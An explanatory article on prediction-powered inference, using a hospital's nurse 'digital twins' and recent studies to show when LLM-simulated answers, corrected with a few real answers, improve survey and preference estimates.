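Developers can use real answers both to check a model and to correct what an AI concludes from it. The main method for correction is prediction-powered inference, which combines many machine predictions with a few real measurements. Its confidence intervals are valid however poor the predictions are. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates the method on data from fields such as astronomy and ecology.

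### Subtracting the average error

Suppose Dana's hospital employs 2,200 nurses and has a digital twin of each. An AI that draws up the rota needs to estimate what share of the nurses would approve of a new shift pattern. It asks 200 nurses chosen at random, then asks all 2,200 twins the same question.

For the 2,000 nurses nobody asked, 62% of the twins approve. For the 200 who answered, 60% of the twins approve but 69% of the nurses do, so the twins' approval rate is 9 points too low. Adding those 9 points to 62% gives a corrected estimate of 71%.

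The AI can reach the same figure by starting from the real answers, since 69 + (62 − 60) = 71. Seen this way, the twins suggest that the 200 nurses are slightly less keen than their colleagues, so the AI raises their average by two points. The general formula is

estimate = ȳ + λ · (ŷ_rest − ŷ_asked).

Here ȳ is the average real answer, ŷ_asked is the average prediction for the people who answered, and ŷ_rest is the average prediction for everybody else. The weight λ controls how much the predictions count. At 0 the AI ignores them, and at 1 it makes the full adjustment. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023) added this weight in *PPI++* and showed how to choose it from the data to make the estimate as precise as possible.

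The estimate stays valid when the model is biased because the bias cancels. If every twin's answer were 20 points lower, ŷ_rest and ŷ_asked would both fall by 20 and their difference would stay the same. For any fixed λ, the estimate is right on average. When the AI chooses λ from the same answers, this holds approximately for large samples.

The cancellation depends on the 200 nurses being a random sample of the 2,200. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, add that the model must not have been trained on the nurses' answers. A model that had memorised them would appear to have almost no error, and the AI would correct the model's other predictions too little. They also point out that no method guarantees a correct estimate from any one sample.

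### Why a correct average isn't enough

The twins make the estimate more precise only if they help to predict which nurses approve. Suppose every twin gave the same prediction, a 70% chance of approval. That could be accurate for the hospital as a whole, but the two twin averages would always be equal, so the AI would learn nothing beyond its 200 real answers. Suppose instead that the nurses rate the shift pattern from 0 to 100 and every twin's rating is exactly 30 points too low. Each prediction would be far off, but the AI could use the real answers to correct the error almost perfectly.

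For a large group, the variance of the estimate, or the square of its typical error, is

Var(y − λŷ) / n + λ² · Var(ŷ) / N,

where n is the number of real answers and N is the number of people with predictions only. The first term shrinks when predictions are high for the people whose real answers are high. Let ρ be the correlation between the two. With the best possible λ, the variance falls by the fraction

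ρ² / (1 + n/N).

For the hospital, n is 200 and N is 2,000, so the denominator is 1.1.

| Correlation between twins and people (ρ) | Largest reduction in variance | Extra real respondents the twins are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.1% | Fewer than one |
| 0.26 | 6.1% | 13 |
| 0.50 | 22.7% | 59 |
| 0.80 | 58.2% | 278 |
| 1.00 | 90.9% | 2,000 |

Because the formula squares the correlation, weak predictions help very little. With a correlation (ρ) of 0.26, even an unlimited number of twins would help only as much as 14 or 15 extra nurses.

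A correlation of 0.80 is close to the highest we could expect, because people's own answers vary. Ahn and colleagues estimated that about 61% of the variation in people's answers to one large survey was stable. If that held here, perfect copies of the nurses that each gave one random answer would have a correlation of only 0.61 with the real answers, since the copies' randomness is unrelated to the nurses'. Averaging many answers from each copy would raise the correlation to 0.78. The copies would then be worth about 251 extra nurses instead of about 103, so removing the sampling noise from a good model is worthwhile.

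The wrong weight can make the estimate worse than using no twins. Suppose ρ is 0.26 and the twins' answers vary as much as the nurses' do. The best λ is then about 0.24. Setting λ to 1 would make the variance 58% higher than with no twins, so the estimate would be only as precise as one from about 127 real answers alone, instead of 200.

A high correlation can also be misleading in an experiment. Suppose half of the nurses read that the new pattern means fewer night shifts, and the other half read that it means more weekend shifts. If people and twins both prefer the first version, their answers will correlate even if the twins contain no information about individuals. Researchers therefore subtract each group's average before calculating the correlation. The remaining correlation, called the paired signal, is high only if the twins predict who is more or less favourable than others who read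 the same text.

### A test on twelve experiments

In September 2026, *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* applied this test to Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of twins built from people's answers to over 500 questions. Wang and colleagues call twins statistically substitutable for some of a study's participants if the twins and the remaining participants together give a valid estimate at least as precise as the full study's. Whether twins are substitutable can depend on the quantity being estimated.

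They reconstructed 12 experiments that each compared two versions of a question. Six of them appear below, with each effect given as the difference, in standard deviations, between the two versions.

| What differed between the versions | Effect in people | Effect in twins | Paired signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved as a percentage or a number | 0.22 | −0.04 | 0.260 |
| Mirror-image political scenarios | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.170 |
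| Price to accept or price to pay | 1.68 | 1.35 | 0.072 |
| 30 or 70 engineers in a group | 0.85 | 3.85 | 0.033 |
| Outcomes framed as losses or gains | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.003 |
| High or low number shown before an estimate | 0.93 | 0.12 | −0.008 |

The twins came close to the average effect of framing, but their paired signal was almost zero. A researcher who looked only at the averages would have judged the twins a success, although they gave almost no information about which people were unusual. The strongest paired signal came from an experiment in which the twins' average effect had the wrong sign. Across all 12 experiments, the median paired signal was 0.028, and only two experiments had a signal above 0.10.

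Wang and colleagues then asked whether the twins' predictions could make up for the missing participants in a study that had recruited only 90% of its planned number. Even with unlimited predictions, this requires ρ² above 0.10, or a correlation of at least 0.316. The best twins had a correlation of 0.260. In 500 simulated attempts at each of the 12 experiments, the predictions never made up the shortfall.

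In a smaller study, with 114 of the 128 planned participants, the twins sometimes seemed to make up for the missing people. In the most favourable experiment, the correlation in the sample was high enough to suggest this in 89 of the 500 attempts. But with so few people the correlation varies a lot by chance, and a study that proceeds only when it is high will tend to overestimate it. In those 89 attempts, the twins reduced the variance by 2.9%, but making up for the missing people required a reduction of about 11%.

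### Newer models and a more favourable question

The twins' profiles may have contained little relevant to these experiments. Wang and colleagues therefore tried a subject where knowing only a person's political party should help a great deal. In an earlier American study, 1,056 Democrats and Republicans had rated how warmly they felt towards each party and how civilised they considered its members. Each side also guessed how the other would answer, and both guessed about twice as much hostility as the other side reported.

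Six language models simulated these respondents. In each of three model families, the newer version came closer to the real averages. When predicting how far each party overestimated the other's hostility, GPT-5.4 was off by an average of 23 points and GPT-4.1-mini by 45. The real overestimates ranged from 24 to 38 points, so even GPT-5.4's error was large.

Paired signal improved less consistently, rising from 0.190 to 0.222 between the two GPT models but falling slightly between two versions of Qwen. The largest reduction in variance was 6.9%, equivalent to about 7% more respondents, from Qwen3.8-27B with 115 real answers. The same model's reductions at five other sample sizes ranged from 2.9% to 6.0%. All of these figures used a value of λ calculated from the whole sample, which a researcher with only 115 real answers would not have.

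The study has important limits. GPT-4.1-mini, now an old model, produced the released answers for the 12 experiments, although another paper on the same dataset attributes them to GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues tested only one way of building those twins, and the model may have encountered these well-known experiments in training. The political test included newer models but covered one subject and used fairly short profiles. A better twin could do better, but these results show that convincing average results are not evidence that it will.

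### Looking for larger gains

*Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* reaches a similar conclusion with a different set of questions. Across 68 questions from Twin-2K-500, Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026) found that the twins reduced the variance by 4.1% on average. For 26 of the questions, the best weight was zero. With λ fixed at 1, the twins made the estimate worse for 37 questions and left it about the same for another 21.

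The researchers made the predictions more useful by using past surveys to decide how many people to ask each question. For each new question, their system estimates A, the variance that remains after the best correction. If the questions are equally important and equally expensive to ask, the number of people who answer each one should be proportional to √A, so a question with four times the remaining variance gets twice as many respondents. Together with the correction, this reduced the average squared error by 11.4% on Twin-2K-500 and by 10.5% on a large political survey. Most of the gain came from moving respondents between questions. Since the twins had barely reduced the variance, A mainly measured how much people disagreed with one another, so a similar plan might work without twins.

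Other studies have found somewhat stronger signals. In *The Mixed Subjects Design*, Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025) proposed treating human participants as the gold standard and model predictions as extra evidence that may be informative. According to Hullman and colleagues, combining 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas with 100,000 predictions in this way gave the precision of at most 11,275 human decisions. By the formula above, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35.

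In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) tested several kinds of simulation with only 100 real answers per question. Without correction, the simulated averages were off by 35% to 86%, depending on the method. Correction reduced the error to about 3% to 5%. The 100 real answers account for much of this improvement, because the average weight on the predictions was only 0.05 to 0.3. The largest gain in precision was equivalent to having 14% more respondents. It came on a question about diet, for which the model had a description of each person's earlier eating habits. The same method gained only 1% on a question about the Supreme Court.

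Fine-tuned models gained only 1% to 3% in that study, although they had the lowest average errors after correction. Fine-tuning also uses up real answers, because a researcher can't use the same ones both to train the model and to correct it. With 1,000 answers, Krsteski and colleagues got the lowest error by using 200 for fine-tuning and 800 for correction.

Larger fine-tuning projects report better results on other measures. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) describes one that trained models on 2.9 million responses and reduced prediction error in unseen experiments by 26% to 30% compared with GPT-4o. Another needed 53% to 69% less real data to match groups' answers. Neither figure measures paired signal. A model can predict a group's answers much better by learning their average and spread, without learning anything about who within the group will disagree.

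In the most recent study, *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (November 2026), Zhu, Hu and colleagues found that simulated participants predicted the direction of effects in three foreign-policy experiments, some with individuals and some with groups. They recommend using simulations to identify treatments worth testing on people. Dana's assistant could likewise use her twin to find questions worth her time, but it couldn't then treat those questions as a random sample when correcting the twin.

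Hullman and colleagues expect better models to help, but only up to a point, because many people don't hold a consistent set of political views and knowing one of their opinions may not reveal another. A practical objection to the whole method is that by the time researchers have enough real answers to measure a model's error well, those answers may be enough for the study. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, conclude that simulated participants should "amplify, rather than fully replace, human subjects".

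### From many people to one person's questions

An assistant that serves only Dana can apply the method by sampling questions instead of nurses. Suppose it has a list of 1,000 decisions it might make for her next year, such as swapping a shift or booking a course, and needs to estimate how many she would approve. It picks 50 at random, asks her about each, and compares her answers with her twin's. It then uses the twin's average error to correct the twin's approval rate for the other 950.

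The Twin-2K-500 results may understate how useful a twin would be here. They reflect how well twins tell people apart, but the assistant needs predictions that track Dana's answers from one question to the next. Zhang and Ma found that twins do much better at this. If the correlation over these decisions were 0.7, Dana's 50 answers would be as informative as about 94. But a model of a typical nurse might do almost as well as her twin, since nearly every nurse likes extra leave and dislikes unpaid overtime.

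The assistant can't use the correction to tell which decisions Dana would reject. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 decisions are routine and her twin overestimates her approval of them by 2 points on average. The other 100 are major decisions, such as changing jobs, and the twin overestimates her approval of those by 30 points. The average error is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 30 = 4.8 points. If the assistant subtracts 4.8 points from every prediction, the overall approval rate will be right, but the routine predictions will be 2.8 points too low and the major ones will still be 25.2 points too high.

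Krsteski and colleagues found something similar in the diet survey. Applying the same correction to everyone reduced the error for six of the seven groups they checked, but raised the error for women from 4.6% to 7.3%.

Dana's assistant could instead correct the two kinds of decision separately. A random sample of 50 would include only about five major decisions, so it would do better to sample 25 of each kind. To calculate the overall rate, it must then count each routine answer as 36 decisions and each major answer as four. This is valid because the assistant knows how likely it was to choose each question. It wouldn't be valid if it had asked about whatever came up that week, or if Dana had skipped the difficult questions.

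The assistant also has to know which decisions belong on the list. One solution, which Hullman and colleagues describe, is to list every combination of a few features. For example, five levels of pay, five commuting times, four shift patterns and five staffing levels make 500 possible jobs. A random sample of these supports conclusions about all 500, even if the model has memorised some of them, but not about jobs that differ in some other way, such as one with no patients.

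Prediction-powered inference can also correct quantities other than averages, such as how quickly Dana's approval falls as the commute gets longer. This is closer to what value learning needs, because a twin that underestimates how much she hates driving may choose the wrong job. High accuracy doesn't prevent this kind of error. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation in which labels were 90% accurate, but the estimated relationship was off by about 30% and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. This can happen when a model's mistakes are related to the feature whose effect a researcher is measuring, such as when the twin makes most of its mistakes on long commutes.

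None of these corrections brings the estimate closer to Dana's values than her own answers are. If she approves because she believes the recruiter's false claim about staffing, the method will shift the twin towards that mistaken approval.

### When the AI chooses the options

The correction also becomes unreliable when the assistant uses the twin to search for the best option. Suppose the assistant subtracts the same number from each of the twin's ratings of 1,000 schedules, so that their average error is zero. The top-rated schedule is still likely to be one that the twin overrates. The subtraction can't prevent this because it leaves the schedules in the same order.

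A confidence interval for the average rating can therefore be valid without revealing a problem with the schedule the assistant chooses. Asking Dana about more schedules chosen at random would narrow the interval without changing this.

A partial remedy is to measure the twin's error over whole searches. The assistant could draw up 50 random lists of 1,000 schedules, find the schedule the twin rates highest on each, and have Dana rate the 50 winners. The average gap between her ratings and the twin's would show how much the twin overrates the winner of a search this size. If the gap were three points, the assistant could subtract three from the twin's rating of the next winner before deciding whether it beats Dana's present schedule. This works only while later searches resemble the tested ones.

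### Carrying a correction to other people

Collecting real answers from every group or person would be expensive, so a developer might want to reuse a correction. Suppose the twins at Dana's hospital underestimate approval of the new shift pattern by 9 points. At a second hospital, the twins predict 50% approval, and the AI adds 9 points to get 59%. The new estimate is right only if the twins make the same average error at both hospitals. If the second hospital's twins were already accurate, the correction would create a 9-point error.

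Wang and colleagues tried this with the political attitudes. They measured the models' errors on the people in the original study and used those errors to correct predictions for 1,387 Democrats and Republicans from Twin-2K-500, who had never answered those questions. With 25 real answers from the original study, GPT-5.4's corrected predictions differed from that study's results by 14.5 points on average, down from 26.5 before correction. With 500 real answers, the difference fell to 3.7.

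However, these figures only compare the predictions for one group with the real answers of another. If the groups differ, a prediction closer to the original study could be further from the truth. With enough real answers, the remaining difference is the gap between what the model predicts for the two groups. For Llama 4 Scout, this gap stayed at about 30 points however many answers the correction used. The model predicted very different attitudes for the second group, and no number of answers from the first group could show whether it was right.

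The weight λ also becomes riskier. When the AI carries a correction from a source group to a target group, its estimate is

ȳ_source + λ · (ŷ_target − ŷ_source).

An error in λ shifts the estimate by the size of the error times the gap between the two sets of predictions. Within one population that gap is usually small, so an error of 0.3 in λ might shift the estimate by less than a point. If the gap is 30 points, the same error shifts it by 9 points.

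For all six models in the political test, estimating λ from 115 real answers gave noisier results than using the real answers alone. Variance rose by 1.3% for GPT-4.1-mini and by 308% for Llama 4 Scout. Setting λ to 1 did better for four of the six models, but it reduced the variance by more than 1% only for GPT-5.4.

Developers can make a transfer safer by giving more weight to people in the source group who resemble the target group. Hullman and colleagues describe a method that combines these weights with a model of people's answers and remains valid if either the weights or the model is correct. But weighting adjusts only for differences the developers have measured. The surest check is to collect some real answers from the target group, even if they are too few to estimate a new correction.

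The same problem arises when an assistant corrects Dana's twin with other nurses' answers. If twins in general are too willing to accept hiring algorithms, the assistant can detect this from the other nurses' answers, and the correction will probably help her. But it can't use those answers to detect an error her twin makes because her interview never covered night driving. Similarly, a correction based on her own answers from last year may no longer fit after she has a baby.
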